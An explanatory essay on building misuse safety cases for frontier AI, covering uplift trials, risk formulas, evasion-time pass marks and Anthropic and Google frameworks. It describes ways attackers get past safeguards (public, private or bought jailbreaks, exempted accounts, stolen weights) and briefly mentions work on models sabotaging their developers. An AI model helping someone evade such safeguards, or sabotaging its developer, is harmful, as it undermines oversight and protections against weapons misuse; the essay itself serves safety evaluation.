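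AI helped much more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and beat experts on three of the four sets with an expert comparison. AI models working alone often did better than the novices they assisted, so attackers who learn to use them well could gain more than these participants did. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

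Both trials tested models from 2025, and their results may already be out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalysed the laboratory trial's records and found that bad advice from the AI explained some of the failures. On the DNA assembly task, the original coding suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right materials and that only 12 of them then succeeded at the bench. According to the participants' notebooks, only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate at the bench could therefore have been as high as 41%, not 21%. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes found in the AI's advice, so a new trial might find a larger effect.

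*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that AISI commissioned from the research organisation RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of varying skill attempted three complete attack sequences, half of them with AI. Most differences were not statistically significant, and hardly anyone completed the harder sequences. On the easiest sequence, completion rates were 18 percentage points higher with AI for novices and five points higher for technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but this difference was not significant either.

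In the cyber trial, AI helped novices most with the first questions in a sequence, perhaps partly by motivating them to continue. If AI also motivates real attackers to persist, it would change the distribution of time they invest, f(t), and the uplift model does not allow for that. Half of the participants with AI also had requests refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups, so the results describe a partly protected model. A developer that used them for p_pre and then added evasion time from its own red team would count some of the same delay twice and underestimate the risk.

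*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial, run by Amazon, in which 527 non-experts wrote attack plans in four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Some planned with only the internet, some used a pre-release AI model from the start, and others used it to revise a plan they had made without it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which involved AI. Amazon had decided in advance that an improvement would count only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then added mitigations, and in a retest the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

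Amazon's standard guards against false alarms but can miss real effects. It includes the Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each comparison when there are many. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, warn that such corrections can hide real risks and recommend also reporting the uncorrected results. They argue that in this field a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. They want trials to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. They also want researchers who claim no effect to show that any difference falls within limits they set beforehand.

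These trials do not provide a single ratio that a developer can put into the uplift model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing written tests, computer tasks and laboratory work, and recommends separate estimates for different kinds of attackers. Even similar trials can produce different ratios. Vaccaro and colleagues list two Anthropic trials in which people drafted plans for acquiring bioweapons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved scores 2.1-fold in one and 1.5-fold in the other.

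### Asking experts for the remaining inputs

No trial can measure how many people will attempt an attack next year or how much damage they would do. Clymer and colleagues survey threat-model experts for these estimates, and also ask them how long attackers will persist and how often they would succeed without AI. Historical records can help estimate the success rate. Gupta and colleagues, for example, derived some of their thresholds from how often known attempts had led to real attacks.

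Careful surveys take a lot of work. The nine experts in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimated ten risk factors at five levels of AI capability for a single ransomware scenario. Each of the 50 estimates required a best guess, a reason and a plausible range, which is meant to reduce overconfidence. The process took weeks or months. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, one group of experts estimates every factor, because thinking about one factor often helps in estimating another.

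Language models can also act as the panel, which would be much cheaper. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses a simulated panel alongside the human one. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites an earlier study in which simulated ratings correlated only moderately with human ones and tended to be more positive. A developer would therefore need to check a simulated panel against people or known outcomes.

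The laboratory trial provided a rare chance to check expert forecasts against results. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports forecasts of the trial from 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual rate. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 40% with AI and 30% without, while superforecasters predicted 16% and 8%. But virologists expected a smaller relative benefit from AI than superforecasters did, which was closer to the trial's pooled estimate. They seem to have misjudged how hard the work is for novices more than how much AI would help.

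Forecasts of actual harm varied far more. A quarter of the forecasters put the chance that humans would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. The forecasts moved closer together after the forecasters saw the trial's results and each other's answers, but they did not necessarily become more accurate.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to suppose that a future trial found AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The median forecast of outbreak risk roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%, whereas in the worked example a fivefold improvement increases the risk fivefold. The forecasters may have expected other obstacles to stop most attackers. But their forecasts also covered accidental outbreaks, which novices' skills would hardly affect, so the implied increase in deliberate attacks could be larger than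 twofold.

### Whether the numbers mislead

One objection to the uplift model is that it turns guesses into a figure that looks like a measurement. The example's uplift of 13.3 seems comfortably below a threshold of 20, but if there could be anywhere from one to 100 attempts a year, the uplift could be from 1.3 to 133. A developer under pressure to release could also choose inputs that give the answer it wants.

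Clymer and colleagues accept that this is "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and advise caution when the conclusion depends heavily on the details, but they believe that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. This seems right, since a developer that refuses to write down its estimates still has to decide whether to release the model, and reviewers cannot challenge guesses they never see. The developer can also use the formulas to find which guesses matter most. If doubling the number of attempts would push the uplift above T but a longer evasion time would bring it back down, the developer knows to focus its research and mitigations on those two estimates.

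The reply is weaker if the developer reports a single number. T is a limit on expected harm, so the developer should compare it with the average result across all plausible inputs, not the result from its best guesses. If one, ten and 100 attempts a year were equally likely, the middle value would give an uplift of 13.3, but the average uplift would be 49.3.

Choosing a cautious value for every input is simpler, but the margins multiply. Doubling the number of attempts, the damage, the time invested and the weekly chance of success makes the estimated risk 16 times as high. Such a large margin could make a developer withhold a model that is safe enough to release. When the result is close to T, it is better to show the whole range and explain which inputs put the uplift above the threshold.

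### When a qualitative argument is enough

A developer does not always need the calculation. Clymer and colleagues give the example of mitigations so strong that jailbreaking the assistant generally takes longer than the time its answers would save. In the worked example, an attacker can do in two weeks with the unprotected assistant what would take ten weeks without AI, which saves eight weeks. If evading the mitigations takes more than eight weeks, attackers gain nothing by using the assistant. The developer can then leave out the number of attempts and the damage from each, which are the two hardest inputs to estimate.

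This argument works only if the comparison holds for nearly all attackers, including those who find a jailbreak online, and for each part of the attack that they could give the assistant separately. At the other extreme, if the red team gets past the mitigations in minutes, the developer can treat the assistant as unprotected without calculating anything.

The comparison also assumes that the attacker could eventually succeed without AI. Vaccaro and colleagues note that if people cannot complete a task on their own, dividing their performance with AI by their performance without it gives infinity. They treat this as a warning that the AI has made a new kind of attacker possible. The time the assistant saves then exceeds any evasion time, so the developer has to estimate how many people would persist long enough to succeed and how much harm they would do.

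## Writing the sketch before the capability exists

A developer can write much of the safety case before the model exists and can be tested. When the possible harm is severe, the developer has to prepare mitigations before it has clear evidence of the capabilities that would make them necessary. Shah and colleagues call this problem an "evidence dilemma".

A developer that waits for evidence of a dangerous capability may have to hold back a finished model while its staff work out who the attackers are and train classifiers to stop them. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

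### What a developer can settle early

A developer can start with the threat model, because an attacker's goals, budget and route to a weapon mostly do not depend on the AI. Experts can then draft the test requests, since each one covers information an attacker needs, whichever model supplies it. They have to guess which stages of the attack the future model will help with most, and later adjust how many requests cover each stage.

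Once the developer has a threat model, it can also draw the argument tree, a diagram showing the top-level claim and the claims that support it. Engineers can build the planned mitigations around an existing model, because a classifier can learn to recognise questions about pathway Y before any model answers them well. Managers can recruit the red team and agree its pay. A separate team can measure how quickly banned attackers regain access to the service, because that depends on the identity checks and not on the model.

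The developer should also decide early who will judge the results and what counts as a pass. Anthropic (2024) did both in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its red team had to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get consistent help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer would make the decision. If the company could not show that a model was far enough below a capability threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

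With that last rule, staff know what to do when tests are inconclusive. But people can still argue about what "highly unlikely" means once the results are in, so a number would be better.

The developer cannot fix the number completely, because a more dangerous model needs stronger mitigations, but it can fix the formula. In the worked example from the previous section, the chance of success rises in proportion to working time. To keep uplift at or below T, evasion therefore has to take at least m times as long as the work, where

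m = R_pre / (T + R_none) − 1

R_pre is the yearly risk with the unprotected assistant, and R_none is the yearly risk with no assistant. With R_pre at 100 and the other two at 20, m is again 1.5, which means six hours of evasion per answer. If tests showed that the unprotected model was twice as dangerous, m would rise to 4, or 16 hours per answer. The developer can agree on this formula a year early and fill in R_pre when the capability results arrive.

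The capability results, the curves showing how much effort it takes to evade the mitigations, and the final inputs to the risk model have to wait until the model exists. Some mitigations may have to wait too. Google accepts in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that it may choose specific mitigations only when a model reaches a capability level, because it cannot always anticipate what will be appropriate.

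### A one-page model sketch

Suppose a developer expects one of its next models to help novices make a biological weapon by pathway Y. Its sketch could start with these decisions, which use the worked example's invented numbers:

- **Top-level claim:** With its mitigations on, the assistant adds no more than 25 units of expected damage a year, of which pathway Y may account for 20.
- **Attacker:** A novice with less than $30,000, who needs ten answers for each week of work.
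- **Mitigations:** Refusal training, input and output classifiers, identity checks, account bans and daily patching.
- **Pass mark:** Evasion takes at least six hours per answer for nearly all red-team members. If R_pre turns out to be above 100, the formula sets a higher mark.
- **Decision-makers:** The chief executive and the head of safety, after reading an outside review. If the evidence is unclear, they do not release the model.

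The claims that support the top-level claim still have gaps:

| Claim | Evidence that would fill the gap | Who supplies it | Result that would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pathways other than Y add no more than 5 units between them | Capability tests on those pathways | Internal testers, using a list that outside experts wrote independently | The model gives novices substantial help on another pathway, or an expert names a credible one that nobody tested |
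| The unprotected model raises the risk along Y to no more than 100 units | A trial of novices with and without the model, plus expert estimates of attempts and damage | An outside research group | The estimate is above 100, so the pass mark has to rise |
| The test requests represent what attackers would ask | A comparison with the questions that trial participants asked | Threat experts who do not work on the mitigations | Participants needed information that the list leaves out |
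| The red team is at least as capable as the attacker | Members' past records, and their results against an older model | The contractor that recruits the team | Novices get past the same mitigations faster |
| Evasion takes at least six hours per answer | Evasion-cost curves from the finished model with all mitigations on | The red team | A jailbreak gets answers faster than this, even with patching |
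| The mitigations run on every route to the model | A harmless trigger phrase sent through every platform | Staff who do not run the classifiers | Any platform fails to block the phrase |
| The developer can correct a deployment within a month | A timed drill on an older model | The incident team, with an outside observer | The drill takes longer than a month |

The developer can fill some of these gaps now. For example, it can run the drill and the trigger-phrase check on its current model, then repeat the check at release. Writing down in advance which results would defeat the safety case also makes it harder for staff to explain away a bad result when a release date is near.

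### Early-warning tests and safety margins

The developer also needs to know when to start completing the sketch. Google uses early-warning tests for this. According to *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026), version 3.1 of Google's framework, published in April 2026, was still the newest in late September.

Google calls its main capability thresholds critical capability levels. Just below each one, it sets an alert threshold to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, experts assess how close it is to the critical level and the company draws up a response plan, which usually involves applying mitigations. When a model reaches the critical level, Google reviews a safety case before releasing the model outside the company. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) also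 describes this review.

The gap between the alert threshold and the critical threshold has to cover both the time between tests and the time the developer needs to respond. Suppose a developer tests every 13 weeks and needs 8 weeks to complete a safety case it has already sketched. A model could cross the alert threshold just after a test, so the developer might not notice for 13 weeks. It therefore has to set the alert threshold at a level its models will reach at least 21 weeks before the critical level. If it needed 23 weeks to write the safety case without a sketch, the gap would have to be at least 36 weeks.

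Faster progress calls for a larger margin in capability. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in training methods. A 21-week margin corresponds to a 1.75-fold increase in effective compute if it grows fourfold in a year, and a 2.5-fold increase if it grows tenfold. In the first version of its framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of further training. The current version instead requires a full assessment before the first external release of each new frontier model. Google may test more often, or move the alert thresholds, if progress makes the margin too small.

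This method relies on capabilities growing without sudden jumps. Shah and colleagues assume that gradual increases in computing power and research effort will not produce large jumps in general capability, though they allow that progress could be very fast in calendar time if AI speeds up research. Even if general capability grows smoothly, a specific skill could appear suddenly, and a model might then pass both the alert threshold and the critical level between two tests.

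Margins are also hard to measure. In their 2024 taxonomy, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing models on easier versions of a dangerous task. The margin is the difference in difficulty between the hardest version the model can do and the real task. It has to be large enough that better tools for using the model would not close it. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold margin in effective compute. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this margin, and that it could not predict margins confidently with its techniques. It had relied on rough predictions instead.

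Google's framework gives the company some discretion too. If Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the response plan may be to move the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the original test was too easy, but a company in a hurry could use it to postpone the work. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the new version as an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

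Version 3.1 also adds tracked capability levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. A model that reaches one needs an assessment of the risk that remains with mitigations in place, but not a safety case. This assessment could provide much of the material for a later safety case. Google has set a tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but not for cyberattacks, so its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses cyber capability only against the critical level.

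The developer has to protect the weights first, because a thief can take them as soon as they exist. Google requires adequate weight security before it continues developing a model that has reached a critical level for misuse, but it requires the deployment mitigations only for external release.

### How much time a sketch could save

The following invented schedule shows where a sketch could save time. Both columns show weeks since the developer detected the capability, assuming staff do the tasks one after another.

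| Task | Starting from nothing | Completing a sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | 6 weeks | Already done |
| Classifiers | 8 weeks | 2 weeks to update them |
| Safeguard evaluation | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Risk model | 3 weeks | 1 week to put in the numbers |
| Review | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| **Total** | **23 weeks** | **8 weeks** |

The sketch saves 15 weeks after detection. The developer still has to do most of that work, but does it earlier, when no finished model is waiting. The comparison slightly overstates the saving, because a developer without a sketch could build its risk model while engineers trained the classifiers. If that developer then needed a week to put in the numbers, it would finish in 21 weeks, and the sketch would save 13.

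The safeguard evaluation takes four weeks with or without a sketch because the red team needs the actual model. A rehearsal on an older model can reveal unclear instructions or faulty grading, but its results do not carry over, because the time it takes to get past the mitigations depends on how the new model responds to disguised requests and how well its refusal training worked. With a sketch, the evaluation takes up half of the remaining schedule, which could tempt managers to cut it short. The developer could instead start testing a late version of the model before training ends, as long as it repeats the tests that later changes might affect.

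### What became of the published sketches

The UK's AI Security Institute began a programme of safety case sketches in 2024, mainly about losing control of AI systems rather than misuse. It expected the sketches to show which evidence and research were missing, so researchers could work on the gaps before more capable models arrived. It also hoped that publishing the sketches would help researchers examine their wide disagreements. Nobody knew whether AI progress would stall before the severe risks appeared, so the institute argued that developers should prepare for both possibilities rather than treat a possible stall as a reason not to start so early.

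The programme involved two frontier AI companies and several research groups, including Apollo Research and Redwood Research. The institute later took part in work on misuse too, and three of its staff helped write the 2025 sketch by Clymer and colleagues. That sketch gave developers a detailed argument to adapt, though Anthropic does not use the sketch's threshold T.

Anthropic outlined its ASL-3 protections in October 2024 and activated them in May 2025. The non-binding outline covered access controls, classifiers, slower monitoring and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. If engineers could not patch a jailbreak at once, they would adjust the model's instructions to reinforce its safety rules in the meantime.

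The system resembled the outline but did not fully match it. As planned, Anthropic built classifiers for inputs and outputs and required two people to authorise sensitive access. It also added a measure the outline had not mentioned, a limit on how much data could leave its servers, which slows down anyone trying to copy the weights. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its policy had pushed it to develop stronger safeguards and that ASL-3 had proved feasible. This is the company's assessment of its own work, and nobody knows how long the work would have taken without the outline.

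For the next tier, ASL-4, *Three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components* (Grosse, 2024) explored how Anthropic might argue that a more capable model would not sabotage its developer's work. One sketch relied on examining the model's internal mechanisms, another on containing the model with outside controls, and the third on analysing the incentives its training created. Grosse stressed that these were not official plans and that none of them fully dealt with the risk.

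Anthropic did not complete any of the three as a safety case. Its first real attempt at one for misalignment was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* in October 2025, which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described as practice for possible future obligations. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, explains that the team had planned to make three largely independent arguments: that the model was not capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend to commit it, and that staff would notice and stop an attempt. None was strong enough alone, so the team instead listed nine pathways to catastrophe and combined a few dozen smaller claims to argue that the risk from each pathway was low.

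Anthropic had never fully defined ASL-4 when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It explained that one company might be unable to provide the strongest protections, and cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now presents its table of capability thresholds and matching mitigations as recommendations for the whole industry. The company plans its own work through a public roadmap of non-binding goals and regular risk reports. These reports still use the tree of claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, supports its conclusion on misalignment with eight main claims, including that the threat modelling is sufficient.

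Work under the roadmap has produced at least one tool that a misuse sketch would need. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a February 2026 goal to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that is at least as good as all the participants in the company's bug bounty combined. Anthropic was only moderately confident it would succeed, but it reported that it had met the goal in October, almost three months early. It can now use this automated red team on future models.

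### Whether a sketch is worth writing

A sketch can go out of date before anyone needs it. Bowman's team had prepared detailed safety cases for hypothetical models, but working with a real deployment changed its focus "quite dramatically". The team had to find out which security measures existed and who would see a warning. A misuse sketch could become outdated in the same way if a model turned out to help most with a pathway that nobody had studied.

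Even then, the developer could probably reuse the risk formulas and review procedure. In the invented schedule, this would cut the total from 23 weeks to 20, even with a new threat model and new classifiers. If the sketch had an even chance of fitting the capability that appeared, the average would be 14 weeks. The developer can improve the odds of a fit by dating each assumption and checking the sketch whenever a new model changes the capability results.

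A greater danger is that the sketch anchors the people who wrote it. After a year of work on one pathway, they may read ambiguous results as confirming that it is the main risk. Once capability results arrive, the developer can counter this by asking someone who has not read the sketch to list the pathways. Bowman's team had its report checked by a separate internal team and by METR, and both disagreed with some details but accepted the conclusion. These reviewers started from a finished argument, so their agreement is weaker evidence that it left nothing out than a matching independent list would be. Anchoring is helpful for pass marks, though, because they are set early to make them hard to change.

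A sketch can also become paperwork that staff update for an audit and otherwise ignore. The best protection is to use the sketch to assign work, giving every gap a named person and a deadline. While writing the pilot report, for example, the team found that two or three of its pathways depended on a file-permissions problem nobody had been tracking. But they found this by asking hundreds of people how the company's systems worked, so a sketch about an imaginary deployment would probably have missed it.

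There is very little direct evidence that sketches speed up a developer's response. Nobody appears to have compared similar developers with and without sketches, and the closest example concerns misalignment rather than misuse. Anthropic had worked on misalignment safety cases for more than two years, yet its pilot report took about six months and appeared well after the model's release. The next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, followed 15 weeks later. The company may have been faster because it could reuse the first report, but that report was a completed argument about real systems, which is a much better starting point than a sketch. Bowman nevertheless advises developers who will need a good safety case in a year or two to attempt "an okay job now".

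## Completing the sketch when a capability is detected

When a model reaches an alert threshold, the developer has to replace the guesses in its sketch with results. It confirms the capability, checks that the threat model fits, updates the mitigations, tests them, calculates the risk and asks reviewers to look for flaws in the argument. It then releases the model, restricts access or waits. In practice, developers overlap these steps and sometimes reverse them. Anthropic, for example, switched on its ASL-3 protections before it knew whether the model needed them.

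### Confirming the capability

Testers start with the unprotected model. If the results are unclear, the developer can keep testing, or record that it cannot rule the capability out and proceed as though the model had it.

More testing gives the developer a better estimate of the risk from the unprotected model and may spare users from unnecessary mitigations. But determining a model's status takes longer as the model nears a threshold, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Assuming the worst is faster, but it leaves that risk unmeasured. The developer must then use the highest risk estimate it cannot rule out, which raises the standard the mitigations must meet.

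If the developer overestimated the model, later trials will show that novices do no better with it than without it. An underestimate will come to light when outside testers or the developer's own staff get the model to do something the tests suggested it couldn't. Easy tests make underestimates more likely, because a perfect score doesn't show how much more the model can do. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, solved every exercise that Anthropic gave it from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, in all ten attempts. Anthropic also admitted that oversights it discovered late in its evaluation of this model had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do.

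### Checking the threat model and updating the mitigations

A sketch that assumes misuse by novices may not fit a model that gives the most help to trained researchers. Anthropic had this problem with biology in June 2026. Its classifiers had blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Its new model, Mythos 5, then beat specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although nobody had trained it for the task. Anthropic was no longer certain that blocking the narrow set was enough, partly because well-resourced groups might use the model for dangerous research.

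The developer can respond to such a mismatch by blocking a whole subject, or by revising the threat model and training more precise classifiers. The broad block is quicker because nobody has to list the dangerous requests first, but it also blocks legitimate researchers. Anthropic chose the broad block for the public version of the model, sending most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model. It said it wanted to release the model as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

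Red teaming will not reveal an outdated threat model, because the red team's requests are based on the same threat model. The problem is more likely to show up when trial participants, or users flagged by monitoring, ask for dangerous help that no classifier covers.

The developer also has to decide how suspicious a request must look before a classifier blocks it. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual uses such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), low-risk dual uses such as scanning public systems, and benign uses such as debugging.

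Anthropic also blocks many requests that are probably harmless in order to catch more of the harmful ones. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this band of requests a "safety margin". Customers complain that the model refuses ordinary work if the margin is too wide, but jailbreaks reach clearly harmful tasks if it is too narrow. A wide margin can also give some warning, because many jailbreaks unlock only the harmless requests inside it, and the developer can study these jailbreaks before someone finds a worse one.

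### Running the evaluation and inserting the numbers

Ideally, the developer tests the exact combination of model and mitigations that it will release. If that combination is not ready, the developer can save time by starting with a similar one, but the results may not apply to the released version. Trying the same attacks on both versions gives some idea of how much the results differ.

The red team's tasks should also be ones that a model without strong mitigations can do. Otherwise, a failure may only mean that the task was too hard. For the tests in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and that model's public version, Anthropic chose hacking tasks that its weaker Opus models could usually complete. The clearest sign of a poor evaluation is that an outside team gets further in a few days than the developer's own team did in weeks.

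The model sketch in the previous section assumed that the unprotected assistant raised the yearly risk to 100 units, which gave a pass mark of six hours of evasion per answer. Suppose a trial now puts that risk at 160. The threshold T and the risk without AI are both still 20, so evasion has to take three times as long as the work (160 / (20 + 20) − 1 = 3). The attacker needs one answer for every four hours of work, so the pass mark rises to 12 hours.

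If the red team needs ten hours per answer, evasion takes 2.5 times as long as the work. The risk with mitigations is then 160 / 3.5, or 45.7, and the uplift is 25.7. These mitigations fail the new mark, although they would have passed the original one easily.

Someone who did not do the calculation should check it using a case with a known answer. For example, if the evasion time is zero, the formula should return the unprotected assistant's full uplift, which is 140 here. The misprinted formula in the 2025 sketch by Clymer and colleagues would return zero, so this check would reveal the mistake.

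### Review and decision

Reviewers should look for the easiest way to make the top-level claim false. Internal reviewers can start at once and see confidential details, while outside reviewers have less to lose if the release is late. If the reviewers object only to the wording, the developer should suspect that they lacked the time or access to find more serious problems.

In the example, the developer cannot justify a general release yet. It could improve the mitigations and test them again, which would delay the model's benefits, including for people who would use it for defence. It could also restrict access, which would keep most attackers from using the model instead of slowing them down.

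With no mitigations, the assistant adds 140 units of risk if all ten of the year's attackers can use it. If vetting keeps out nine of them, the assistant adds 14, which is below T. The developer could therefore give vetted users an unprotected model as long as fewer than one attacker in seven gets access, since 20 / 140 is one seventh. But an attacker who can fool the vetting or steal a partner's account is probably more capable than the average novice, so the share of attackers who could get access without exceeding T is smaller.

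Any of these decisions can go wrong. After a general release, the developer may find that people are using working jailbreaks, and after a restricted release, it may find leaked passwords or activity on a partner's account that resembles an attacker's. A decision to wait is harder to check because nobody sees the attacks it prevented. Waiting also achieves little if a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker mitigations.

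### Claude Opus 4

In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its standard protections, known as ASL-2. It had judged the model to be far enough below its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which a model reaches if it can significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or use them. But the model had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. After the launch, Anthropic decided to put the stricter ASL-3 protections on its next, most advanced model even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It wanted the protections ready early and expected to need practice running them.

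That model was Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. It did better than its predecessor on tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside red-teamers reported that it performed differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so it activated ASL-3 protections as a precaution and said it might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary. It concluded that the model did not need the next tier, ASL-4.

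By then, much was ready besides the October 2024 plan. Anthropic had consulted weapons experts, and red teams had attacked earlier versions of its classifiers. It had also run a bug bounty on the ASL-3 classifiers using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which became a permanent bounty on Opus 4 at launch. It had set up a way to exempt vetted users and hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks.

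Anthropic's policy required it to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. In its safeguards report, Anthropic took this to mean identifying the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in the way. It acknowledged that a stricter reading might require it to cover every path or stop every attack, but thought the benefit would not justify the burden. This reading of an unclear rule is defensible, but Anthropic set it out in the same report in which it concluded that it had met the standard. Outsiders could be more confident that the results had not influenced the reading if Anthropic had fixed it in advance.

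The report covers seven ways in which an attacker might get sustained help:

- using a publicly known jailbreak
- finding a private one
- buying one
- exploiting an exempted account
- stealing the weights
- using a stolen copy that someone else has made available
- asking harmless-looking questions

Anthropic considered the first the most important and argued the others were unlikely. For example, an attacker who relied on a private jailbreak would have to find it well before the bounty hunters did. This assumes that bounty hunters report what they find. The top reward was $26,000, or about $520 an hour for a jailbreak that takes 50 hours to develop. Anthropic said it might raise the rewards if it learned jailbreaks were worth more elsewhere.

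The four people who beat all eight questions in the February 2025 challenge took an average of 50 hours, and none took less than an estimated 33. Their jailbreaks also tended to produce worse answers, with fewer of the expected details than an unprotected model's answers on seven questions and slightly more on the other. Anthropic pointed out that testers moved on as soon as an answer passed, which explains much of the difference.

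This evidence came from a different system, whose classifiers blocked questions about chemical weapons, while those on Opus 4 at first covered only biological weapons. The deployed classifiers were also smaller, and Anthropic had tuned them to block fewer harmless requests. To address these differences, the company tested the new classifiers on successful attacks from an earlier bug bounty. They blocked 98.3% of the attacks, compared with 93.1% for a system that had withstood thousands of hours of red teaming. This is encouraging, but replaying old attacks doesn't test how well the classifiers would block attackers who adapt to them.

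Anthropic did not design the ASL-3 deployment measures to stop jailbreaks that work on only a few questions, or to hide widely available facts such as the chemical formula of sarin. The measures also did not cover harms outside the four weapons categories, such as cyberattacks.

Anthropic was slow to settle whether its models had reached the threshold. In April 2026, it still wrote that it was hard to be confident either way about Mythos Preview, a much stronger model. By then, its policy let it examine the question in less detail when it already had sufficient mitigations. In June, it said it was treating Mythos 5 as having the capability. A precaution can therefore remain for more than a year without anyone measuring the risk it was meant to reduce. That may be acceptable while the mitigations are much stronger than necessary, but calculating that margin requires an estimate of the risk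 from the unprotected model.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. In tests, the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and exploit them with minimal human guidance. Outside testers had it attack a simulated corporate network, and it completed the full attack, which they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours.

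The public first heard of the model about two weeks before its announcement, when Anthropic accidentally leaked a draft blog post. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that the draft warned of models that would exploit flaws faster than defenders could respond.

Anthropic announced the restricted release on 7 April. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was for them to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic monitored their use but did not block any requests, because defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers. As in the worked example, whether the release was safe therefore depended mainly on who got access.

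Anthropic does not appear to have published a safety case sketch for cyber misuse before this, though it may have had one internally. The company said explicitly that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. A separate compliance framework set out two levels of cyber risk. At the lower level, a model gives meaningful help with known attack methods but still needs people for large operations. At the higher level, it runs whole operations by itself and develops new methods. Anthropic later placed Mythos 5, the strongest model at hacking it had ever tested, at the lower level but still added mitigations. The restrictions seem to have come from managers' judgement of the test results, not from a rule tied to the risk level.

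The company did have parts of a sketch. It could reuse the methods behind its biology classifiers, and it had sorted risky cyber requests into categories and decided which ones a general release should block. It also planned to try the new mitigations next on a less dangerous model.

That model, Claude Opus 4.7, came out on 16 April (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic had tried during training to reduce its hacking ability specifically, and released it with classifiers that blocked prohibited and high-risk requests. Security professionals could apply for an exemption. The release came only nine days after the Glasswing announcement, so Anthropic must have started building the classifiers before the announcement.

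Strengthening the mitigations took longer. When Anthropic introduced its next model, Claude Opus 4.8, in late May, it said that models as capable as Mythos still needed stronger cyber mitigations before general release (9to5Mac, 2026). In early June, it expanded Glasswing to around 200 organisations. In the month before the general release, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the mitigations.

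On 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is available to the public and has cyber mitigations, while Mythos 5 lacks them and is available only to vetted partners. In Fable, a small detector reads the model's internal activity and passes suspicious conversations to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block them. When a conversation is blocked, Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

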